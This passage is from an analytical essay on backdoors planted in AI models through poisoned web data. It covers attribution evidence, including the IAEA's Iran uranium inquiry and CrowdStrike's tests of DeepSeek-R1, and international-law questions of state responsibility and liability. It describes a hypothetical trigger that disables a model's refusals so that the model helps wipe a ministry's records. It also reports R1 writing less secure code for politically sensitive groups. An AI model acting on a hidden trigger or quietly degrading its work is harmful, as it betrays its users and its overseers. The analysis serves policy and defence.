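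Evidence that other companies' models also respond to the trigger would not help B decide whether C planted the backdoor or A did so through the web, because both explanations predict it. B would need evidence about who was responsible. If the odds were 1.8 to 1 in favour of C, and B found a payment record that was ten times as likely to exist if C was responsible as if A was, the odds would rise to 18 to 1.

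### The uranium particles in Iran

Nuclear inspectors once had to test a similar excuse. In 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, found particles of enriched uranium in Iran of types missing from the country's declared stock. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% U-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction, and fast-spinning machines called centrifuges can raise that share. Uranium with 20% or more U-235 is highly enriched. Iran said it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2% with centrifuges and that the particles had arrived on imported parts. The United States alleged that Iran had made the material, according to the Associated Press' *Tests Support Iran's Claims on Uranium* (2005).

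Iran's conduct gave good reason for doubt. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) says Iran denied testing centrifuges with nuclear material, refused to let inspectors take samples at a workshop in Tehran, removed the equipment and renovated part of the site. Iran admitted the tests only in October 2003, after inspectors had lost the chance to take samples with the equipment still in place.

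The agency nevertheless investigated the claim. It took about 300 samples at places where Iran said it had made, processed or stored centrifuge parts. Imported parts carried both low and highly enriched particles, while parts made in Iran carried mostly low-enriched ones. Samples from the imported parts and the workshop showed enrichment of up to about 70%, but almost no depleted uranium, which enrichment leaves behind as waste. The agency also found some particles enriched to about 54% in a pilot plant that had not yet begun operating. These results supported contamination as the explanation. But particles enriched to about 36% were concentrated in one room of the workshop, and information from the country that had supplied most of the parts suggested that not all the highly enriched particles came from that country. The agency kept investigating other explanations, including secret enrichment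 and undeclared imports of uranium.

To get further, the IAEA needed samples from the source. Although its reports do not name the supplier country, ElBaradei credited Pakistan's "active cooperation" in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*. But Pakistan barred inspectors from its facilities and at first hesitated to hand over samples, the Los Angeles Times (2005) reported. In May 2005, centrifuge parts from Pakistan reached the agency's main laboratory in Vienna, according to Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Receives Pakistani Centrifuge Components, Uranium Samples* (2005).

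The tests took until August. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), a follow-up under the same title, concluded that they "tend, on balance, to support" a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles, but reached no definite conclusion about the rest, particularly the low-enriched ones. An IAEA (2006) brief the following January said the source of the low-enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones was still under investigation. Iran had concealed much of its programme, yet this excuse seems to have been largely true. Similarly, A's past lies would give B reason to check a claim about C more carefully, but they would not refute it.

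Iran's claim was testable mainly because the proportions of isotopes in uranium depend on how it was produced. Many of the particles found in Iran contained unusually large amounts of U-236, which suggested that the producer had started with uranium recycled from reactor fuel. Iran could not easily have given its own uranium the same composition as Pakistan's. Text has no such property, so anyone can write the same documents as C or copy C's letter for letter.

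The agency also obtained a sample from the alleged source. Pakistan could accept the consequences of supplying one because the scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network had already been exposed. C would have to hand over evidence of its own secret operation, which it has no reason to do. B can consult many crawl archives and other companies' models without asking C, but these are only a partial substitute, because they can show that the poison was on the web but not who put it there.

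The IAEA also had inspectors, a laboratory and legal authority to ask questions, but no agreement gives any international body that role for AI models. A could have one advantage over Iran, because its stored corpus and saved snapshots would preserve the evidence.

Deception was also a smaller problem in the Iranian case than it would be for a model. None of the explanations the agency listed involved someone spreading particles on purpose, whether Iran to create an excuse or a foreign state to incriminate it. A poisoned document is deliberate by definition, so inspectors would have to consider both possibilities from the start.

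### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

A dispute over DeepSeek's R1 shows how little the available evidence can settle about a model's hidden behaviour. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested the published parameters directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

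The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a bank or an organisation run by Uyghurs. The descriptions had nothing to do with the tasks. They ran every combination five times, or 30,250 requests per model. A language model graded the code, and in 85 test cases it agreed with a human 91% of the time about which programs were vulnerable. When the request contained no sensitive words, 19% of R1's programs had serious flaws, compared with 27.2% when the request was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

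CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, although the difference is only eight percentage points. The company says several other descriptions also had statistically significant effects, including mentions of Uyghurs and the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking results, since it gives no figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other Tibetan customers.

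By a rough calculation, the Tibetan figure alone is weak evidence that the wording increased the number of flaws. Each description produced 250 programs, so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 in a baseline of the same size. If the wording had no effect, chance would produce an increase this large in about 1.5% of comparisons, or one or two out of 120.

R1's refusals are much harder to attribute to chance. It declined to write code for the Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases R1 wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning and then refused to answer. Because CrowdStrike was running the bare model, the refusals must have come from its parameters.

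Several explanations for the insecure code remain. In September 2025 CrowdStrike raised the possibility that DeepSeek had taught the model to sabotage certain groups, according to TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for*. By November CrowdStrike thought this unlikely. It suggested that DeepSeek had trained R1 to follow the Communist Party's political line, as Chinese rules for AI services require, and that the model had come to associate names such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. If that is right, DeepSeek planted a political disposition on purpose but caused the insecure code by accident.

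The training data could also be responsible without any political intent. Code from Tibet may come from less experienced programmers, which would fit TechSpot's report that R1 wrote its most secure code for customers in the United States. This explanation works less well for the Falun Gong, which has its headquarters in the United States. The highest rate of insecure code reported in September, over 42% against a baseline of about 23%, was for the Islamic State, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*. Most governments and AI companies oppose that group, so the result does not point specifically to the Chinese government. It would fit a model that writes worse code for any group it has learned to associate with harm.

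B would have reached a quick answer by judging who benefits. The American congressman Darin LaHood told Politico that the research showed the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine US national security. Uren considers that conclusion not entirely justified on technical grounds.

Comparing R1 with other models did not settle the cause either. CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, but that model probably inherited the behaviour, so it cannot serve as an independent check. A more useful test would be to run the same tasks on the pretrained model from which DeepSeek made R1. If that model also wrote worse code for Tibetan customers, the web data would be the more likely cause; otherwise, DeepSeek's post-training would be. The pretrained model is public but does not follow instructions reliably, so researchers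 would have to rewrite the tasks as unfinished programs for it to complete.

An inspector would need DeepSeek's post-training data, which the company has not published, to distinguish sabotage from a side effect of training. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese law requires AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so the Chinese government could probably obtain evidence that a foreign state lacks.

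## Which state answers for the harm

Suppose that before B discovered the trigger, an intruder used it on a copy of A's model running in one of B's ministries. The trigger switched off the model's refusals, and the model helped the intruder write software that wiped the ministry's records. B wants compensation. It has A's certificate and some evidence about who planted the backdoor, but not enough to be sure.

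### What makes a state responsible

The general rules are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), whose 59 articles are not a treaty, though courts treat many of them as customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if its conduct breaches one of its international obligations and is attributable to it, meaning that the conduct legally counts as the state's own. Articles 20 to 25 list six excuses (consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity), which do not include honest mistake. A state with no excuse owes full reparation for the injury it caused (Article 31).

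The articles contain no general requirement of intent or negligence. Whether A has to have been careless depends on what A promised.

If a private company trained the model, its conduct is not normally attributed to A. But A's officials signed the certificate, and Article 4 makes the acts of a state's organs, such as its ministries, armed forces and courts, acts of the state. B would therefore base its claim on the certificate, not the training. The position is different if a state laboratory trained the model, or if one of A's ministries runs it as a service. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that when a military cyber command fields an autonomous system, Article 4 settles attribution, regardless of who or what carried out the action.

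That argument could also hurt B, because the ministry that ran the poisoned model is an organ of B. If the model had damaged a network in a fourth state, that state could argue that the damage was B's act, and B would need an excuse.

Article 7 covers officials who exceed their authority. If an engineer at A's state laboratory plants a backdoor against orders, the act is still A's as long as the engineer was acting in an official capacity. The same act by an engineer or chief executive of a private company is not A's unless A directed or controlled it. A duty to supervise the company would narrow this gap by making A answer for its own poor supervision.

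### Whether C broke any rule

If C's intelligence officers published the poisoned documents, Article 4 makes the publication C's act. States often prefer to act less directly, for example by hiring a marketing firm or encouraging sympathisers. Article 8 covers people who carry out the conduct on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

The International Court of Justice has read "control" narrowly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels and helped choose their targets. But it did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' violations of humanitarian law, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States controlled the operations in which they occurred. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the court applied this test of "effective control" to the Bosnian Serb forces who murdered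 more than 7,000 men at Srebrenica. It found that Serbia had supported those forces but had not directed the massacre.

A firm that posts comments written by C's agents is acting on C's instructions, so its conduct would be attributable to C. C probably would not be responsible for volunteers who write their own text after a general appeal to flood the web. For a network like Pravda, a court would want evidence that the Russian government directed the publishing, not just that the websites served its interests.

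Even with proof that C published the documents, B or A would have to name a rule that C broke. *Attacking Big Data*, a 2024 article by the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen on the US military academy's website Articles of War, considers the similar question of whether the United States could lawfully poison the data China uses to develop AI. They think such an operation is unlikely to be a use of force, and that international law has no rule against cyber sabotage as such.

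Corn and Jensen saw a possible breach of the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. In their view the intended outcome matters most, so poisoning might be coercive if it was meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative.

C's case is harder to fit into that rule than the operations Corn and Jensen had in mind, which corrupt another state's datasets. C only put text on the web, where A's crawler collected it. The backdoor also put no pressure on A to decide anything, since A didn't know it was there. A could reply that a backdoor in a model its government depends on takes away its control of its own administration. That argument is stronger if the model does government work than if it recommends restaurants.

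Governments also disagree about whether a cyber operation can violate sovereignty without being coercive. The United Kingdom has said that there is no separate rule against such violations. France said in 2019 that another state breaches its sovereignty when it produces effects on French territory by digital means. On that view, a planted behaviour that wiped a ministry's records might well be a breach, but publishing a web page that nobody had yet collected for training would not be.

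In 2026 Lawfare, a website on national-security law, published an article calling for a new protection against unauthorised state access to AI training infrastructure, on the ground that existing rules don't cover access without harmful effects or coercion. Such a rule would help against a state that broke into A's computers, but not against C, which never needed access to them.

Another gap is that states mostly poison data in peacetime, while the laws of war apply only once an armed conflict exists, as Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, points out in *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026). If the poisoned system later fails in a war, those laws govern its use during the war but not the earlier poisoning. White notes that human-rights law may constrain some poisoning of civilian systems, but much of it remains uncovered because that law applies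 only in limited ways outside a state's own territory.

White proposes revisiting the Martens Clause, a provision in treaties on the laws of war under which principles of humanity still protect people in cases no treaty covers. He would ask whether the poisoner could foresee harm to civilians, how essential the damaged system was, and whether anyone could reverse the effect. He concedes that the orthodox view confines the clause to armed conflict, and that extending it would provide neither detailed rules nor a way to identify the culprit. A court is unlikely to base a judgment against C on the clause alone.

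The norm that best fits this case comes from a group of government experts at the United Nations, who agreed in 2015 that states should seek to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions" in digital products. The norm is not binding, so C can ignore it without legal consequence even if C endorsed it.

B therefore has a better claim about the use of the trigger than about its planting. Destroying a ministry's records has a concrete effect inside B, and more governments would regard it as unlawful. But B would have to prove that C used the trigger, and not a criminal who had learned of it. If B takes countermeasures against C (steps that would normally be illegal but that the articles allow in response to a wrongful act) and C turns out to have done nothing unlawful, B is itself in breach.

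### A promised result or promised effort

The case against A depends on the kind of promise A made. A duty of result requires a state to achieve a particular outcome, such as a model with no hidden behaviours. A duty of conduct requires reasonable effort, which lawyers call due diligence, and a state can meet it even if harm occurs.

Under a duty of result, B has to show only that the trigger works on the exact parameters that A certified. A is liable even if it was honest and careful, and B does not need to know who planted the backdoor, so evidence about archives, authorship and motive is unnecessary.

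| Who planted the behaviour | A promised the result | A promised reasonable effort |
|---|---|---|
| C, through the web | Breach | Breach only if A omitted reasonable steps |
| An employee of a private developer | Breach | Breach only if A or the developer's supervision fell short of what A had promised |
| An employee of A's state laboratory, acting in that capacity | Breach | Breach, because the sabotage is A's own act |
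| A's government | Breach | Breach, and bad faith |
| Nobody (an accident of training) | Breach if the treaty covers "hidden" behaviours, but not if it covers only "planted" ones | Breach only if A omitted reasonable steps |

The last row shows the risk of drafting a treaty to forbid "planted" behaviours, because A can then suggest in any dispute that the behaviour was an accident.

Other proposals for AI treaties also rely on results. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a system in which states could guarantee that the AI agents they deploy obey treaties. If a state gives this guarantee without qualification, one working trigger could put it in breach even if none of its officials intended that.

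### What A must have known

The case closest to A's position is *Corfu Channel* (1949). In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain first said that Albania had laid the mines, then that Yugoslavia had done so with Albania's help. The International Court of Justice found neither claim proved and never established who had laid the mines. It still held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody.

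Because a state that controls an area can keep foreign investigators out, the court let Britain use circumstantial evidence to prove that Albania knew about the mines, provided the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania's control of the waters was not enough proof by itself. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and experts who visited the coast concluded that its lookouts would have seen ships laying mines. Even if the mines had been laid at the last moment, Albania could have warned the destroyers, which its guards had spotted nearly two hours before the first explosion.

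This reasoning gives B an important procedural advantage, but B's case against A is weaker on the facts. A controls the corpus, the test records and possibly the only copy of the parameters, so B could ask a court for the same freedom to draw inferences. If A refused to let anyone examine its corpus, a court might draw conclusions from the refusal. But A's "lookouts" were software filters, which would probably miss varied and fluent prose, so the poison's presence in the corpus does not show that A must have seen it.

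*Corfu Channel* becomes a much greater legal risk for A once someone there notices the hidden behaviour. The court relied partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A model is not territory, and no court has extended the duty to warn to a model's hidden behaviour. But if A runs the model on its own soil and keeps quiet after a scanner raises an alarm, its position will look very like Albania's in that case.

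*Bosnia v. Serbia* describes what due diligence requires. Serbia had not carried out the genocide at Srebrenica, but the Genocide Convention also obliged it to try to prevent one. The court called this a duty of conduct, meaning that a state does not have to succeed but must use "all means reasonably available" to it. How much that involves depends on how much influence the state has. The duty begins when the state learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it. Serbia was in breach because it had strong links with the Bosnian Serb leadership and did nothing.

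Bosnia received no compensation, however. The court would have awarded it only if Bosnia had shown with sufficient certainty that Serbia would have prevented the massacre if it had tried. B would face the same requirement. Suppose A skipped a scan like Microsoft's. If the trigger that harmed B produced a fixed response, B could argue that the scan would probably have prevented the harm. If the backdoor was instead planted through the web and switched off refusals, B would have no detection rate to cite. It could then prove that A was careless and still win only a declaration that A had broken its promise.

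International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, which is whether the harm would have happened without the conduct, from legal causation, which is whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. B's difficulty over the missed scan concerns factual causation. A could also dispute legal causation, since a stranger's decision to use the trigger came between the certificate and the loss. That objection is weak if the certificate was meant to protect B against such a stranger.

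### Whether published research made the risk foreseeable

Foreseeability determines when A's duty to look for poison began, and whether A can later call the poisoning an unforeseen event.

A could hardly say that nobody had thought of this risk, because B can point to a public record that goes back at least to the work of Carlini's team in 2023. Anthropic, a leading developer, was one of the organisations behind the 250-document result that Souly's team published in October 2025. In 2026 the subject reached defence and policy readers. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies published a memorandum on the national-security risks, Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026). The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an AI-generated summary from an incident monitor, described a covert trade in planting false data and backdoors and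 warned of foreign interference. It is weak evidence of what happened in China, but it shows that the concern was in circulation.

A would answer that B has described the risk too broadly, since knowing that burglary exists does not make every burglary foreseeable. A would define the relevant event as a foreign state's web pages disabling refusals in a large model that has been through full post-training. No published experiment has produced that event, and no government has confirmed a case between states. A could add that laboratory research on what is possible is weak evidence of what will happen, and that no developer could keep up if every published attack created a duty.

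Both descriptions are accurate, and the better one depends on the legal question. The broad one seems right for due diligence, because the duty begins when there is a serious risk, even if the state doesn't know the exact attack. Keeping records of sources, filtering the data, and scanning the parameters also address poisoning in general, so A doesn't need different precautions for each payload. A should therefore have taken those steps for a model trained after October 2025. It is less clear whether poisoning was a serious enough risk for an earlier model. The narrow description still matters when a court decides how much A had to spend, since a state may reasonably spend less on a danger that experiments have failed to produce.

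*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) would be stricter with A. It rejects the argument that designers deserve less responsibility because they cannot predict what a complex AI system will do, and says that going ahead despite a grave risk should increase responsibility. The article concerns threats to human life and human-rights law, so it applies better to a model in a weapons system than to a translation program. Its reasoning counts against A because the research that makes the risk known also shows that no test reliably excludes it. If A knew both and still signed an unqualified certificate, it chose to take the risk.

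### What reasonable care might include

An international court would have to decide what a reasonable state would have done, and would probably look at existing standards. The clearest legal text on poisoning is Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, measures against AI-specific weaknesses must include, "where appropriate", steps to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks on the training data.

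Those verbs cover more than a search before release. A developer that followed them would limit the sources it collects from, check the corpus and the finished model for poison, plan how to respond to alarms, be able to repair the model, and monitor it in use. Even if A did the first two carefully, it could still fail because it had nobody to receive a warning.

Article 15 is only one sign of reasonable care. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, and the Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national-security purposes. The article's duties begin only on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*). If A is outside the EU, the Act binds it only for products it sells there. The words "where appropriate" leave much of the article's content open, and *Robustness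 and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings both in Article 15 and in Article 55, the separate rule for the most powerful general-purpose models. Still, 27 states have agreed in law that developers must guard against data poisoning, so A can't easily argue that this precaution was unusual.

The standard of due diligence will rise over time. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's Seabed Disputes Chamber advised that due diligence can become more demanding as scientific knowledge advances and when activities are riskier. A treaty that listed fixed tests would lose this flexibility unless the parties updated the list.

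### Force majeure

If A promised a result, it might admit the breach and plead force majeure. Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, makes it materially impossible to perform an obligation. C's operation was beyond A's control, but A would also have to show that it was irresistible or unforeseen and that it made performance materially impossible.

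The hardest part of a force majeure plea is proving impossibility. In 1990 an arbitral tribunal ruled on France's treatment of two of its agents, who had sunk the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand. France had agreed to keep them on a Pacific island for three years but took them home early, and it pleaded force majeure for one of them on medical grounds. The tribunal rejected the plea because force majeure requires absolute and material impossibility, not just greater difficulty or burden. Keeping its promise to B would have been burdensome for A but possible, since A could have withheld the model or trained it on text that C was unlikely to have reached.

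Article 23 also denies the excuse to a state that helped to cause the situation or assumed the risk of it. A did, in a sense, help to cause it by choosing to train on the open web. But under the International Law Commission's commentary, a state does not automatically lose the excuse if it contributed unwittingly, by acting in good faith in a way it might regret in hindsight. Assuming the risk is a more serious problem for A. The commentary requires the assumption to be unequivocal and directed towards the states to which the duty is owed. A certificate addressed to B that guaranteed there were no hidden behaviours, "whoever planted them", would meet that test. A certificate that said only "The model has no hidden behaviours" is less clear, and A might argue that it was describing its model, not accepting the risk.

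If A promised only reasonable effort, force majeure is of little use to it. If A took reasonable steps, there is no breach to excuse, and force majeure does not cover possible steps that it skipped. Even if the plea succeeds, A may still have to pay, because Article 27 leaves open whether a state with a valid excuse must compensate the other for material loss.

### Three ways to share the loss

States can decide in a treaty who pays for the harm. Their choice affects what they do before anything goes wrong, and whether state A tells state B if it finds a backdoor in its own model.

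Under a fault rule, A pays only if it was careless, so it has a reason to take the agreed precautions but little reason to do more. If A was careful and nobody can prove C's part, B bears the loss, so B will test the model itself and keep it away from its most sensitive systems. C loses nothing, and benefits from a long dispute over whether A's filters were good enough. Reporting a backdoor would pose little risk to a careful developer but would give B evidence against a careless one, and many developers would not know in advance how a tribunal would judge them. The rule could also discourage A from running new scans on old models, because a scan that flagged a possible backdoor would create a duty to act.

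Strict liability makes A pay whether or not it was careless. The precedent is the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. Liability for damage to another state's spacecraft in orbit depends on fault. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars. The Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981, without a trial over whether its engineers had been negligent.

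The reasons for strict liability for damage that satellites cause on the ground apply quite well to A and B. The people underneath a satellite cannot inspect or control it, and could seldom prove what its builders did wrong. B is in much the same position with A's model, except that B chose to use it. Strict liability would lead A to spend money on detection as long as this cost less than the harm it prevented, to train on older text, or to refuse certificates for dangerous uses. B might become careless, although the convention reduces or removes liability to the extent that the claimant state's gross negligence or intent to cause damage contributed to the loss.

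A treaty on AI would rely heavily on that exception, because if any working trigger entitled B to payment, B could plant poisoned documents itself and collect. C would also have an extra motive, since every successful poisoning would cost A money, and C could tip B off to make sure A paid. The convention contains no exception for sabotage by a third state. A 1969 convention on oil pollution has a similar exception, which exempts shipowners from strict liability if someone else caused the whole spill on purpose. For poisoned models, the same exemption would cover nearly every case, and A would again have a strong reason to blame C.

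Strict liability can encourage or discourage A from reporting a backdoor, depending on whether it has already caused harm. If nobody has used the backdoor yet, A owes nothing for past harm and can avoid future payments by warning B at once. If the backdoor has already caused harm that B has not traced to the model, reporting it gives B grounds to claim compensation from A, so A is tempted to stay silent.

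The last arrangement makes A and C jointly liable, so B can recover the whole loss from either, and whichever pays can demand a share from the other. The Space Liability Convention applies this rule when several states launch an object together. General international law already comes close to this rule when separate wrongs cause the same damage. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain obtained a judgment against Albania for its full claim, about £844,000, although somebody else had laid the mines. Albania refused to pay, and the two governments did not settle until 1992.

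In principle, joint liability helps B because it need not wait for proof against C. In practice, B would collect from A, which signed a treaty and can be found. A would then have to pursue C, prove its involvement, name a rule that it broke, and find a court that C has accepted, because the International Court of Justice can decide disputes only between states that consent. C would change its behaviour only if it expected A to succeed. Joint liability does give A a strong incentive to report early and cooperate, because to recover anything from C it needs an untouched corpus, dated records and B's logs of who entered the trigger.

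None of the three rules deters C much unless C has promised not to poison training data and the others can show that it did. For ordinary uses, a fault rule with a written list of precautions would be fair to A and leave B with a tolerable risk. For a model with access to weapons or hospitals, strict liability is easier to justify, provided the treaty caps the payment and requires B to show that the trigger is not an ordinary jailbreak.

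### Clauses that would make reporting worthwhile

A's decision to report can be put as a simple comparison. Let R be what reporting costs A, L what A would owe if B discovered the backdoor later, F any additional penalty for hiding it, and p the chance that B does discover it. Reporting is cheaper when

R < p × (L + F)

Suppose, using invented figures, that R is $20 million, L is $100 million and there is no penalty for hiding. A saves money by staying silent unless it thinks B has more than a 20% chance of finding out, and for a long random trigger the chance may be far lower. If a treaty set F at $100 million and protected A enough to reduce R to $5 million, reporting would pay at any chance above 2.5%. The treaty needs both the penalty and the protection, because a duty to report leaves R high unless states that report are protected, and protection alone gives a state that expects never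 to be caught no reason to report.

The duty to notify other states has a precedent in nuclear law. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union made no announcement until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, states had adopted a convention requiring prompt notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. A similar clause for AI models would have to settle when the duty begins. If the supplying state had to report only confirmed backdoors, it could keep investigating indefinitely. If it had to report every alarm, a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate run on hundreds of models would produce so many notices that the receiving state would soon ignore them. A workable rule would require notice within a few days of any alarm that the supplying state's engineers could reproduce. The notice should go through a secure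 channel, because anyone who learns the trigger can use the backdoor. The supplying state would also have to warn other states that use the model.

**Protection for prompt disclosure.** In November 2021, South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa. A state that loses its export market the day after an honest report will likewise learn that disclosure is punished. A treaty could require B not to treat a prompt report as proof of bad faith, not to cancel unrelated contracts, and to waive penalties for the false certificate. It should not waive compensation for harm already done, or protect a government that planted the backdoor itself. Otherwise A could plant a backdoor, use it for a year, and report it as a discovery when exposure looked likely. Dated scan records would help show when A first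 had an alarm, though A could still keep a secret set of results.

A joint body could investigate suspected poisoning much as states investigate air accidents. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashed leads the inquiry, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it may send representatives. The inquiry aims to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. For a model, experts from A and B could examine the corpus, saved snapshots and logs together, with outsiders checking the work. A would worry about its trade secrets and B about its ministry's files, so the treaty would have to settle access in advance. Separating the inquiry from the claim for money would make engineers more willing to talk, but the separation could not be complete. B would use whatever the inquiry found, and if A were guilty, it would have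 reason to obstruct the inquiry under any rules.

B should not have to keep a dangerous model running while the two states settle who is to blame, which might take years. The treaty could require A and B to suspend the affected uses as soon as B shows that the trigger works and similar strings do not, and state that suspending them is not an admission of responsibility. If the trigger is a rare string, B can block it in the software that passes text to the model and keep the rest of the service running. This would not work if the trigger is in everyday use, such as a file path that B's staff type all day, or if the model may contain other triggers.

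Replacing the model with an earlier version may not help either, because both versions may have learned from the same web pages. C could also exploit easy withdrawal. It could plant a harmless but striking backdoor, then leak the trigger during a crisis so that B switches off a system it needs. B would be safer if it kept a substitute from a developer that trained on different data, and if the treaty allowed ministries to suspend only the tasks that the backdoor could affect.
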